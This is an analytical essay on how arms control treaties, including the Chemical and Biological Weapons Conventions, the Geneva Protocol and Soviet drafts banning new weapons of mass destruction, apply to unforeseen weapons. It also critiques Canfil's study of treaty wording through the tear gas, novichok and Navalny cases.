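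The ban covers agents whose types and quantities have "no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as prophylactic or protective work. Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example by developing a vaccine, and protective work might include testing masks or detectors. A laboratory can therefore keep a small sample of a dangerous germ, but it would struggle to justify several tonnes. Another clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use of these agents.

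Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly defines chemical weapons to include "toxic chemicals and their precursors" (the ingredients used to make them), except when intended for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so a factory owner who sincerely wants a chemical for industrial use still breaks the rule by holding far more than the industry could need.

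The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through "its chemical action on life processes". This part of the definition describes an effect, so the convention combines wording by effect with wording by purpose. It covers all such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", including those produced by plants and those designed by chemists or AI models.

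The convention recognises four groups of permitted purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that don't depend on toxicity, such as the use of a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines the permitted purposes for chemicals and treats all others as forbidden. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out, the convention does not define "chemical weapons purposes". This makes the ban useful against inventions, because a state that finds a new hostile use for a chemical has to show that its purpose is on the permitted list, and can't argue that the drafters overlooked it.

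The definition also covers munitions, devices and equipment specifically designed for use with such chemicals. Each part counts as a weapon on its own, so a government can't escape the ban by storing the chemical and the shells in separate buildings.

### Why the chemical convention also has lists

The convention also has three schedules, or lists of chemicals. According to a note in the definition of a toxic chemical, they identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". They help governments decide what to declare and inspectors decide where to look. People sometimes mistake them for lists of what is illegal.

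Without such lists, the general definition would be unmanageable, because no organisation could inspect everyone who holds something poisonous. Chlorine, for example, is a common industrial chemical that armies have also used as a choking agent. The drafters therefore focused on known agents and their main ingredients. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons, including sulfur mustard and several nerve agents. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes.

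A chemical missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules can still be a chemical weapon, though it escapes most routine declarations and inspections. This is one reason states later added the novichok nerve agents to the schedules. The ban can therefore apply to a new substance immediately, but the system for enforcing it may have to wait for an amendment.

### The unlisted chemical and the self-replicating agent

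The table applies five kinds of text to two of the hypothetical weapons. The self-replicating agent appears twice because the results depend heavily on whether it is a living organism or a non-biological machine.

| | Unlisted chemical | Self-replicating organism | Self-replicating machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of named agents | No | No | No |
| Protocol on undetectable fragments | No | No | No, unless it injures with such fragments |
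| Environmental modification convention | Only hostile use above the threshold | Only hostile use above the threshold | Only hostile use above the threshold, and scholars could dispute even that |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, unless the purpose is permitted | Only if it makes a toxin | Only if it harms by chemical action |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Only if it is a toxin | Yes, unless the purpose is peaceful | Doubtful |

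The unlisted chemical is the easiest case. It poisons people, so it meets the definition of a toxic chemical, and a state that holds it for use in war has a chemical weapon.

Some gaps remain. The definition refers to harm to humans and animals, so a chemical that killed only crops would not count as a toxic chemical. Hostile use of it might breach the environmental convention, but only if the damage was large enough. The exception for law enforcement creates another gap. A riot control agent is defined as a chemical that is not on any schedule and whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure. A state could present a new incapacitating chemical as a riot control agent and keep it legally for its police, though using it as a method of warfare would remain illegal.

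A third gap is in the convention's definition of a production facility. The definition covers plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, and plants that make any other chemical suitable for weapons if that chemical has no permitted use above one tonne a year. The second category can include unlisted chemicals. But the definition excludes plants that can make less than one tonne, so a small team could produce a chemical weapon, and clearly break the law, in a building that does not legally count as a chemical weapons production facility.

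The self-replicating organism is also fairly easy to classify. A microbe with no counterpart in nature is still a microbial agent, and the parties have said that artificial creation makes no difference. Article I doesn't require the agent to cause disease, so an organism that destroyed fuel or building materials would still be a biological agent, though its owner might find it easier to claim a peaceful purpose, such as breaking down waste.

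The machine is much harder to bring under the convention, which covers "biological agents" but does not define "biological". A state that wanted to keep the machine would rely on the word's ordinary meaning, under which something made of metal or silicon isn't biological, even if it spreads like a germ. The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" doesn't help much, since it concerns how an agent came into being and doesn't widen what counts as one.

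Other states could answer that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a term's ordinary meaning to be read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The biological convention exists to stop people from using agents that spread and multiply as weapons, and the machine is dangerous because it does both. These states could also point out that the convention covers viruses, which many biologists do not regard as alive. That argument would be strong for a machine built from proteins or genetic material. Covering one built from metal or silicon would require a very broad reading of the text, and a state that stood to gain from the machine would have a credible argument for rejecting that reading.

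The Chemical Weapons Convention might apply instead, depending on how the machine did its damage. If it released a poison, the poison would count as a toxic chemical and the machine as a device for delivering it. If it cut tissue mechanically, the convention would not apply. A machine small enough to take molecules apart would fall between these two cases, because mechanical and chemical action are not sharply distinct at that scale.

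The environmental convention applies to the Earth's "biota", or living things, and its negotiators listed an upset in a region's ecological balance as an example of what it covers. If a state released machines that consumed a neighbouring country's vegetation, the release could well meet the threshold. Whether the state had manipulated "natural processes" would depend on the same question that divides Jarose from most other scholars. The ban protects only parties, of which she counts 78, and a breach occurs only after damage, which is far too late for an agent that nobody may be able to stop once it starts to multiply.

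### What each kind of wording costs

Technology-specific wording leaves gaps, and an AI system could search for them much faster than a person. But narrow wording is also clear, so a state that breaks the rule can't easily claim to have misunderstood it. Governments may also accept a narrow ban because they know what they are giving up.

Effects-based wording can cover mechanisms that nobody has thought of, so it is the natural choice for the new-effect device. Its weakness is that a weapon's effect on people may be uncertain until somebody uses it, and the state that developed it will usually have the best data. The blinding laser negotiators had medical specialists who understood the injury. For a completely new kind of injury, experts would have to work out what the weapon did before judging whether it was severe enough. A ban can avoid some of this delay by covering harm that a weapon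 "may be expected" to cause, as Additional Protocol I does for environmental damage, but states can then dispute the forecast.

Purpose is hard to prove because it depends partly on someone's intentions. Some delegations raised this objection when negotiators discussed a version of the laser protocol that depended on the purpose of an order. The ICRC replied that criminal courts deal with intent all the time. They do, but they can question witnesses and demand documents, while a government that suspects another state often has to judge intent from outside.

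The words on types and quantities are meant to make this easier, because outsiders can sometimes observe what a laboratory holds and how much. They work best for weapons that an army needs in bulk. According to the OPCW, some nerve agents can kill in milligram amounts, so a modest stock of a potent new chemical could be militarily useful and still look like a research supply. For the self-replicating agent, quantity is even weaker evidence, since a single sample could grow into an arsenal. The main evidence is then the type of agent, and one with no known peaceful use should arouse suspicion, although its owner can say that people find peaceful uses through research.

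A general purpose criterion also needs a category to apply to. The drafters of the two conventions could leave individual agents unnamed because the categories "chemical" and "biological" covered them. They could not have named a category based on a physical effect that nobody had discovered. The UN definition of 1948 was an attempt to avoid this problem by referring to comparable destructive effect.

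The criterion also works only if states have agreed that hostile use of anything in the category is wrong. They have agreed on this for poison and disease, so an army has no acceptable reason to hold either for use in war. No such agreement exists for explosives or drones, which every large army holds for use in war. Drafters who copied the criterion into a treaty on armed drones would have to ban all of them or find another way to single out swarms.

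## How broad and narrow rules fared when new weapons appeared

The wording of a ban limits what lawyers can argue, but a government with a valuable new weapon may still reject their arguments. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) offers a theory of why some old rules extend easily to inventions while others have to be renegotiated, and supports it with an experiment and two episodes from the history of chemical weapons. The experiment is informative within limits, but the account of one episode, about the novichok nerve agents, misreads the Chemical Weapons Convention. When that error is corrected, the episode supports a different conclusion.

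### Vague words and general words

Political scientists have usually thought that precise treaties work better because they leave states less room for evasion. Canfil accepts this for weapons the drafters know about, but he thinks precision backfires for weapons they don't know about.

He distinguishes vagueness from generality, two kinds of imprecision that people often confuse. A vague term has unclear boundaries, so reasonable people can disagree about what it includes. A general term covers a wide category. A term can be one without the other. For example, "large gun" is vague but fairly narrow, while "firearm" is broader and has clearer boundaries.

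According to Canfil, vague treaty terms lead to disagreement because a state that wants a new weapon and a state that fears it can each find a credible reading that suits it. General terms help interpreters agree, because people classify a new thing by asking whether it is a type of something they already know. If a new weapon is plainly a type of thing the treaty bans, a government that denies this loses credibility.

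He illustrates the point with a rule made famous by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which bans vehicles from a park. Suppose that in 1885 a town had instead banned "horse-drawn carriages". The rule would have kept out horse carts and let in baby carriages, as the town presumably wanted. The first motor car appeared a year later. No horse pulled it, so its owner could have driven through the park until the town rewrote the rule. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered the car immediately, because almost everyone would agree that a car is a vehicle.

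But "vehicle" is imprecise too. The townspeople could argue about whether a skateboard or the baby carriages count as vehicles. Canfil notes that in one theory of how people form categories, membership is a matter of degree, so people with different experiences can disagree about marginal cases. The self-replicating machine is a marginal case of a "biological agent". The new-effect device is even harder to classify, because it may not fit any category that existing treaties name.

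In Canfil's view, a ban's wording also determines which side has to act. If an old ban covers a new weapon, states that lack the weapon can accuse its inventor of a violation, and the inventor has to defend itself. If the ban doesn't cover it, those states have to persuade the inventor to negotiate, and the inventor can ask for something in return. Canfil therefore expects states confident of staying ahead in technology to prefer narrower rules.

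### An experiment with a fictional satellite

Canfil tested the theory on 450 people with legal training, whom he recruited through national security law societies at five American law schools. Most were advanced students or recent graduates, and about two-fifths reported some experience practicing law. They competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing legal advice about a new satellite. Canfil asked for at least half an hour of work, and the median participant spent more than two hours.

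The exercise was set in 2039, when a fictional treaty allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. A country has invented a new satellite and would exceed its limit if the satellite counted as restricted. Canfil randomly varied three features of the exercise, each of which had two versions, so there were eight combinations:

- **The satellite.** The familiar version differed only slightly from earlier satellites. The novel version followed a path that never exactly repeated, under the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
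- **The treaty.** The specific text described orbits around a "planetary barycenter", or centre of mass. The less specific text referred to any "gravitational centerpoint".
- **The client.** Participants advised either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite, which called it a top national priority.

Participants said whether the treaty restricted the satellite and how confident they were. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point scale, on which higher scores meant greater confidence that the satellite was restricted.

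| | Familiar satellite | Novel satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Specific text | Restricted | Mostly permitted |
| Less specific text | Mostly restricted | Mostly restricted |

Participants readily applied the specific text to the familiar satellite, with an estimate of 1.659 points in favour of restriction, but were much less willing to apply it to the novel one. The interaction term, which measures how much the effect of specific wording depended on novelty, was −4.837 points, a very large change on a scale that spans six points.

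Participants who advised the inventing government scored only 0.272 points lower than those who advised the neutral office, a gap that chance could explain. Among participants who recommended restraint, those advising the neutral office relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while those advising the government put more weight on its credibility and legitimacy.

The result for the specific text is not very surprising, because Canfil wrote it so that the novel satellite arguably fell outside it, and the participants noticed. The result for the client is more interesting, because the government's advisers had a reason to look for a loophole in the less specific text and mostly did not claim to have found one.

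The contest is still a weak test of how governments behave. It rewarded clear and persuasive legal reasoning, with a senior law professor among the judges, and participants did not risk their jobs if they disappointed the fictional client. The fictional treaty also overrode all other relevant law and had no provision for withdrawal, and participants had to ignore outside information. A real government can leave a treaty, cite what its negotiators said decades ago, or appoint more compliant lawyers.

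The sample also limits the findings. A third of the participants were not American, and Canfil found no sign that their answers depended on legal tradition or their home country's type of government. But only about one in ten came from an autocracy. These roughly 45 people were spread over eight versions of the exercise, too few to reveal anything except a large difference, and all of them had studied at American law schools or had other ties to them.

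Canfil mixed the two kinds of imprecision, which is the most serious limitation for the theory. Two of the four provisions in the less specific text were general and two were vague. He did this on purpose, reasoning that if vagueness encourages evasion, the general words would have to overcome that effect. The result is therefore good evidence that general words can work in a partly vague treaty. But no group read a text that was only vague, so the experiment did not test whether vagueness makes interpreters disagree.

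The novel satellite was also recognisably a satellite. In that respect it is much more like the unlisted chemical, which is new but belongs to an old category, than like the new-effect device.

### Tear gas in Vietnam

Canfil's historical example of success is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has fewer than 350 words. It condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids ...". It names no specific chemical, and Canfil found little sign that its negotiators discussed tear gas.

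Manufacturers began selling tear gas to police forces in the nineteenth century, and armies used it early in the First World War before turning to lethal gases. But between 1958 and 1962, the United States developed much more potent versions, which officials called riot control agents. At least one was known to kill 1 to 2% of the time.

In March 1965, the press reported that American and South Vietnamese forces had used riot-control agents, including tear gas, in combat. President Johnson's officials expected the criticism to pass because police around the world used tear gas. The Secretary of State called the agents more humane than ordinary weapons, and the Secretary of Defense walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that its effects wore off. But the reaction abroad was overwhelmingly negative, even among close allies, and Johnson required the Army to get his approval before using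 the agents again.

The legal question became more pressing in 1969, when President Nixon wanted the United States to join the protocol, which it had helped to write but had never ratified. He wanted to join partly to gain influence over coming negotiations on a new chemical weapons treaty, and he ordered a review of whether the country could do so and still use tear gas in war. The reviewers concluded in August that most opinion probably favoured the broader reading, under which the protocol covered tear gas. Only two allies would openly support the narrower reading: Australia, which had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa.

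American officials also considered a reservation that would exempt riot control agents, but they feared this would amount to admitting publicly that the protocol otherwise banned these agents. In 1975, the United States joined the protocol, and President Ford issued Executive Order 11850, which renounced the first use of riot control agents in war.

This supports an important part of Canfil's theory. The protocol did not list specific gases, so American lawyers could not easily argue that tear gas was exempt because it was not named. The military objected to losing tear gas, which it wanted for clearing tunnels, but the broad wording still influenced the US government, even though the United States was not yet a party to the protocol.

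Other factors had a similar effect, though. Nixon wanted something from the other parties, the war was controversial, and tear gas was useful to the Army but not decisive. A government might hold out much longer for a weapon that could win a war. Canfil concedes that some technologies are so advantageous that states may refuse to give them up even when everyone agrees on the law.

The agreement was also incomplete. Ford's order made the renunciation a matter of national policy and kept exceptions for defensive uses that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war. The government never explicitly admitted that its earlier use had been illegal. States later wrote a specific rule into the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of relying on general language. Article I, as reproduced by NTI, contains a separate promise "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

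### The novichok attacks

Canfil contrasts the Geneva Protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is about 400 times longer. Soviet chemists developed the novichok agents in secret during the Cold War. The United States reportedly knew of them by 1990 but did not raise them in the negotiations over the convention, because it feared exposing its intelligence sources. As a result, the convention's lists did not include them.

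Canfil says those lists contain every substance the convention bans. He argues that after an attacker used novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, other states had to amend the convention before they could accuse Russia of violating it. He concludes that a long, specific treaty failed where a short, general one had succeeded.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion bans all toxic chemicals held for forbidden purposes, including those not on its lists. The annex that contains the lists states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019). Canfil suggests that a general ban on nerve agents would have closed the loophole for unlisted agents, but the convention's existing ban was already broader than that.

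Eleven days after the Salisbury attack, the leaders of France, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom said that any such use by a party was "a clear violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention", according to the UK government's *Salisbury attack* (2018). Novichok was not added to the convention's lists until two years later.

Further evidence comes from the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020, after the parties had added novichok agents to the convention's lists. The OPCW (2020) found that the poison was similar in structure to the new entries but was not listed. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, had already said that the convention treats any poisoning with a nerve agent as a use of chemical weapons (The Moscow Times, *Chemical Arms Watchdog Voices 'Grave Concern' Over Navalny Case*, 2020). After the laboratory results, he urged the parties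 to uphold the norm against chemical weapons and did not suggest that the poison's absence from the lists made its use lawful.

The disagreement over Salisbury was mainly about who was responsible. Canfil writes that everyone agreed Russia was behind the attack, but Moscow denied responsibility, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. A government that denies carrying out an attack does not need to argue that the weapon was legal.

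Canfil also makes factual errors about the victims and the amendment. He writes that the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and four other people died, but the Skripals survived. A public inquiry, summarised in Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025), found that Russian military intelligence officers tried to assassinate Skripal on 4 March 2018, that President Putin had authorised the attack, and that the officers recklessly discarded the bottle that had held the poison. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died on 8 July from exposure to the same poison.

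States adopted the amendment by consensus on 27 November 2019, less than 21 months after the attack. Canfil says they reached a compromise in June 2020, more than two years after the attack, but that is when the amendment took effect. Under the convention's procedure for changing its annexes, the amendment bound every party 180 days after formal notification, and no state had to ratify it (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019).

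### What the lists changed

If the convention always banned novichok as a weapon, the episode is a comparison of two kinds of wording in the same treaty rather than an example of a narrow treaty failing. The general definition covered the new agents from the beginning, although the specific lists did not. That fits Canfil's theory quite well and is encouraging for anyone who wants a ban to cover unlisted chemicals.

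But the correction leaves Canfil without a case in which a new weapon was legal because a treaty lacked general wording. A footnote in his paper contains a better candidate. The Treaty of Versailles severely limited Germany's conventional weapons after the First World War but did not cover rockets, and so unintentionally encouraged German work on them. By the end of the next war, Allied intelligence was shocked to find Germany about twenty years ahead.

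Novichok's absence from Schedule 1 still weakened enforcement, because the rules on declarations and verification are particularly strict for that schedule, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*. Before the amendment, a state could have kept a small amount of novichok in a laboratory, called it research, and avoided those rules.

A listing also makes an accusation easier to prove. If a chemical is unlisted, an accuser has to show that its owner's purpose is forbidden. This was easy in Salisbury, where someone had used the agent to attack people. It would be much harder with a new chemical in a military laboratory.

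States can only list weapons they know about, and a treaty organisation may take years to learn enough about a new one. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered discussing novichok agents years before the Salisbury poisonings but decided against it because they had very little information. If a government used AI systems to design a new agent in secret, inspectors might again work for years from a list that omitted it.

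A list can miss chemicals closely related to those on it. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding whole families of molecules to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list. By one estimate, these families included at least 300 billion theoretical structures, many with low toxicity. Russia wanted a much narrower description. It first objected to the Western proposal but changed its position once other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals, according to Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The parties adopted both proposals together in a few seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

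About ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned Navalny with an agent they did not cover. The poisoning supports what Canfil says about specific rules much better than it supports his claim that novichok was legal.

### Disputes under a general rule

General wording does not always produce agreement, as a later dispute over Navalny's death shows. He died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments said laboratory tests had found a lethal frog toxin in samples from his body, according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026). The toxin comes from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. The governments reported Russia to the OPCW, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK, allies say they're convinced Kremlin critic Navalny was poisoned* (2026).

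Russia rejected the accusation. Its representative also argued that the OPCW could not discuss the matter because toxins fall under the biological convention, not the chemical one (Lenta.ru, *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального*, 2026).

The chemical convention's text gives this argument little support, because the convention covers toxic chemicals of any origin. The OPCW states that both conventions prohibit toxin weapons, and the chemical convention's Schedule 1 lists two toxins by name. But the argument is convenient for Russia, because the OPCW has laboratories and inspectors and the biological convention has neither.

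Canfil's theory is partly consistent with this. General wording left Russia with a weak legal argument, and the five governments did not accept it. Britain later imposed sanctions on two Russian researchers whom it linked to the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Still, Russia made the argument despite its weakness. Canfil separates whether states agree on what a rule covers from whether they obey it, and here Russia disputed both the facts and the rule.

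There is also some evidence for the part of the theory that the experiment did not test. The chemical convention does not define "law enforcement", one of its permitted purposes. According to CBW Events, negotiators deliberately left the term ambiguous because they needed compromises to reach consensus on the whole treaty. The parties have since argued for years about chemicals that act on the brain and spinal cord and can make people unconscious.

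In 2019, Australia, Switzerland and the United States sought a decision that releasing such chemicals into the air was inconsistent with law enforcement, and many states supported them. OPCW advisers had been raising concerns about related chemicals since 2003. Although the ban was broad, its vague exception had allowed the dispute to continue.

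## A clause covering all future weapons of mass destruction

Russia and its accusers disagreed about which of two conventions covers a toxin, but the new-effect device may fall under neither. To cover it, a treaty would need a catch-all clause, written for weapons that its drafters cannot name. In 1948 the United Nations adopted wording that might serve as one, and from 1975 the Soviet Union tried to turn that wording into a treaty.

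### What "comparable" would measure

The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 to establish where its mandate stopped, because another UN body handled atomic energy. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the definition included atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb or other weapons" on the list. The office's *New weapons of mass destruction* (1977) explains that the commission realised such weapons might be developed.

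The definition did not ban anything. A rough boundary is enough to divide work between committees, but a government deciding whether to cancel a weapons programme needs to know whether a ban covers the weapon.

The word "comparable" leaves open, among other things, which weapon a new one should be compared with. An atomic bomb can destroy a city, while a single chemical shell may kill a handful of people. Because the definition refers to the atomic bomb "or other weapons", a lawyer could argue that a new weapon qualifies if it matches the least destructive weapon listed. By that standard, a large conventional bomb might qualify too.

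It is also unclear whether to compare single weapons or whole attacks. In one night in March 1945, American bombers dropping ordinary incendiary bombs on Tokyo killed roughly as many people as the atomic bomb killed at Hiroshima on the first day. The raid took hundreds of aircraft, and nobody classifies an incendiary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction. The drone swarm raises the same difficulty, since a hundred million insect-sized drones could cause mass casualties even though each one is a minor weapon.

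Whether a weapon is covered also depends on the kind of damage it does. The definition covers biological weapons, which leave buildings standing, so killing people must be enough. But it includes only "lethal" chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that a device that disabled a city's population without killing anyone would fall outside it. A device that destroyed electrical equipment is harder to classify. It might injure nobody directly, but thousands might die over the following weeks as hospitals and water pumps failed.

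According to TIME's *Armaments*, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay wanted instead to include any invention that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. His test has the advantage of not depending on existing weapons, but floods and earthquakes also vary enormously in how many people they kill.

The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, both binding, apply to all "weapons of mass destruction" as well as nuclear weapons, but neither defines the term or appoints anyone to decide whether a new weapon qualifies. *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, an online entry on the history of the phrase, quotes an interpretation from a 1985 master's thesis, under which the space treaty covers weapons developed later, judged by their effect and destructiveness. If that interpretation is right, states have already accepted a catch-all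 clause, though only for places where few of them planned to station weapons.

### The Soviet drafts

In September 1975, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the UN General Assembly to discuss a ban on developing and making new types of weapons of mass destruction. In his letter, which the Assembly published as *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1975), he argued that recent treaties had slowed the arms race in certain areas but had not stopped the general build-up. He also wrote that science had reached a point where states could create weapons even more dangerous than nuclear ones. He wanted an agreement that would prevent such weapons without hindering economic and scientific progress.

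The draft treaty attached to the letter was less ambitious than its title. Each party would promise not to develop or manufacture new types of weapons of mass destruction, or new systems of such weapons. But in place of a list of banned types, Article I had only a bracketed note: "to be specified through negotiations on the subject". If new areas of weapons development emerged that the agreement did not cover, the parties would have to negotiate about extending it, but they would not have to agree. An unforeseen invention would therefore have stayed legal until those negotiations succeeded.

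Enforcement was weak as well. A state that suspected another of cheating would first consult it and could then complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The complaint had to include evidence, but the draft gave nobody the right to carry out inspections. A party could also leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A state that discovered a decisive new weapon, or one of its rivals, might well have considered the discovery such an event.

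In December, the UN General Assembly (1975) annexed the draft to a resolution and asked the main negotiating body in Geneva, then called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, to work out a treaty with the help of experts. Members discussed the subject in plenary and informal meetings the next year, according to the annual report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976).

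The same report describes much faster work on the environmental modification convention. The United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts of that treaty, and the conference set up a working group to negotiate the text, which opened for signature in 1977. The conference considered both proposals at the same time, but only the environmental one dealt with a recognisable activity and had the support of both superpowers.

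In August 1977, the Soviet Union submitted a revised draft that was much closer to a catch-all clause. It covered weapons based on known scientific principles that nobody had yet used for mass destruction, and weapons based on principles that scientists might discover later, if they were at least as destructive as existing weapons of mass destruction. Its examples included weapons that would harm people with particle beams, very low-frequency sound or electromagnetic radiation. The new-effect device fits the part about future discoveries almost perfectly.

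### The Western reply

The United States, Britain and their allies answered that states can only ban weapons they can identify. They argued that a treaty broad enough to cover every possible invention would be too vague for its parties to know what they had promised, and that no one could design verification for it, because inspectors look for different things in different kinds of weapons programme. The Western governments also thought that several of the Soviet examples were either speculative or already covered by other negotiations. They preferred to watch scientific developments and negotiate a separate treaty whenever they could identify a new type of weapon.

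Soviet diplomats replied that this would be too late. Once a weapon exists, the armed forces and companies that developed it have reasons to defend it, so states should act while there is nothing to give up. The long delay before states banned blinding lasers gives this argument some support.

The Western objection about definition is harder to answer than the one about verification. Under the 1977 draft, a government could have read "as destructive as" however it liked, and the draft offered no way to settle what the phrase meant. The verification objection is less decisive in principle, because the same governments had accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, and the general ban in the later Chemical Weapons Convention does not depend on its inspection lists.

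The Soviet Union's own conduct, though, was the best evidence for the Western worry. When Gromyko wrote his letter, his government was running a large, secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention. A second unverified promise, covering weapons that nobody could describe, would have given other states little protection.

### From a treaty to a subject under review

In 1978, the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament adopted wording that both sides could accept. Paragraph 77 of its Final Document called for effective measures to prevent the emergence of new types of weapons of mass destruction based on new scientific principles, and for efforts to prohibit them, as the Soviet Union wanted. It also allowed for specific agreements on particular types that states identified, which was the approach Western states favored. The paragraph did not settle which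 approach should come first.

The disagreement continued in the UN General Assembly, where *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1981) passed with 116 votes in favour, none against and 27 abstentions. The Soviet Union, India, Brazil and Pakistan voted for it. The United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan abstained, as did Sweden, Austria and Ireland, which belonged to no military alliance. China did not vote. The abstaining states included three of the five recognised nuclear powers and several of the countries most capable of inventing a new weapon.

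The subject became less divisive after the Cold War, and the Assembly adopted the 1999 resolution of the same title without a vote. But the Assembly asked for much less in the later resolutions than in the first. In 1975, it asked negotiators to work out the text of a treaty as soon as possible. In 2017, it asked the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the earlier Geneva body, only to "keep the matter under review, as appropriate".

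This review is meant to produce recommendations, "when necessary", on "undertaking specific negotiations on identified types of such weapons". The resolution calls on all states to give those recommendations "favourable consideration". It repeats the 1948 language about comparable destructive effect only in the preamble, where the Assembly says it is determined to prevent such weapons from emerging.

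If a government announced a device based on a new physical effect, the resolution would not make it illegal. Somebody would first have to identify it as a new type of weapon of mass destruction. The Conference on Disarmament would then have to recommend negotiations, and because it decides by consensus, the government that announced the device could block the recommendation if it were a member. Governments would then have to consider the recommendation, negotiate a treaty and ratify it. No state would have to take any of these steps, because General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding.

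The resolution comes up every three years. In 2017, the draft's 36 sponsors included Belarus, Russia, Indonesia, Egypt and Nigeria. Ghana was the only sponsor that had abstained in 1981. In early November 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the latest version with 177 states in favour. SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, a Belarusian report based on a foreign ministry statement, names China, Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the 20 co-sponsors. The ministry presented the result as proof of the initiative's relevance.

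It would be a mistake to count the 177 states that voted for the resolution as supporters of a general ban. They agreed to keep the subject on an agenda but gave up no weapon or research programme, and the Assembly has adopted the Western method of waiting until specific types of weapon are identified. The vote does show that almost every government accepts the aim in the abstract, which might help if a specific danger appeared.

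### The radiological weapons treaty

The Western method was also tested, on radiological weapons, and the test did not go well. These weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They were unusually good candidates for a preventive ban because the 1948 definition already named them, physicists understood them, and no army was known to have fielded one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main elements of a treaty and submitted them jointly in Geneva in July 1979.

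Other states objected to the text almost at once. It excluded nuclear explosives because the nuclear powers would not have signed a treaty banning their own arsenals. Several non-aligned states feared that this exclusion would make nuclear weapons look legitimate. Sweden argued that an army could release far more radioactivity by bombing a nuclear power station than by building a special weapon, and wanted the treaty to ban such attacks. The United States and others thought this was a separate subject, but the issue became much harder to set aside after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in June 1981.

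The negotiators worked on both questions through the 1980s, and the committee responsible last met in 1992 without having produced a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament still lists radiological weapons in the same agenda item as new types of weapons of mass destruction.

Low military interest probably contributed to the failure. It made the ban easy for the superpowers to accept, but it also meant that no government had an urgent reason to compromise, and other states could use the talks to pursue something they cared about more. A powerful new invention would create more urgency to reach a deal, but also more reluctance to accept a ban. Identifying a weapon is not enough to get it banned, even when the two strongest military powers agree.

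### The new-effect device under a general ban

If the 1977 Soviet wording had become law and an AI system working for one of the parties discovered a new way to injure people, many devices based on that discovery would still be legal. The clause would cover only weapons of mass destruction, so it would not apply to a rifle-sized device that injured one person at a time, however new its mechanism. It would not have covered the blinding laser for the same reason. Such a catch-all clause applies only above a certain scale of harm, which most new weapon classes might never reach.

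A larger device could qualify, but the evidence would arrive gradually, and the inventor would have most of it first.

| Stage | Evidence of destructive effect | Who would probably have it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Theory and laboratory measurements | The researchers, and others if they publish |
| Design | Simulations of a possible device | The developer |
| Testing | Measured effects on materials, animals or equipment | The developer, and foreign intelligence if the test is visible |
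| Use | Casualties and damage | Victims, doctors and other governments |

The Soviet drafts banned development, so in principle they applied from the design stage. At that stage, however, the claim that a new device could kill as many people as an atomic bomb is a forecast. Experts in many countries can check a simulation of a familiar explosive against decades of measurements, but a simulation of a newly discovered effect depends on whatever the inventor has measured so far, which another government might not be able to reproduce. If the inventor's AI system estimated a much smaller effect, outsiders would have no good way to show that the estimate was wrong.

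Nobody would have clear authority to decide the question either. Each party, including the one with the device, would at first interpret the clause for itself. The only formal remedy in the Soviet draft of 1975 was a complaint to the Security Council, supported by evidence the accuser would probably lack. If the inventor or one of its allies were a permanent member, it could veto any action on the complaint. A full-scale test would make the accuser's case much stronger, but by then the inventor would already have a working device.

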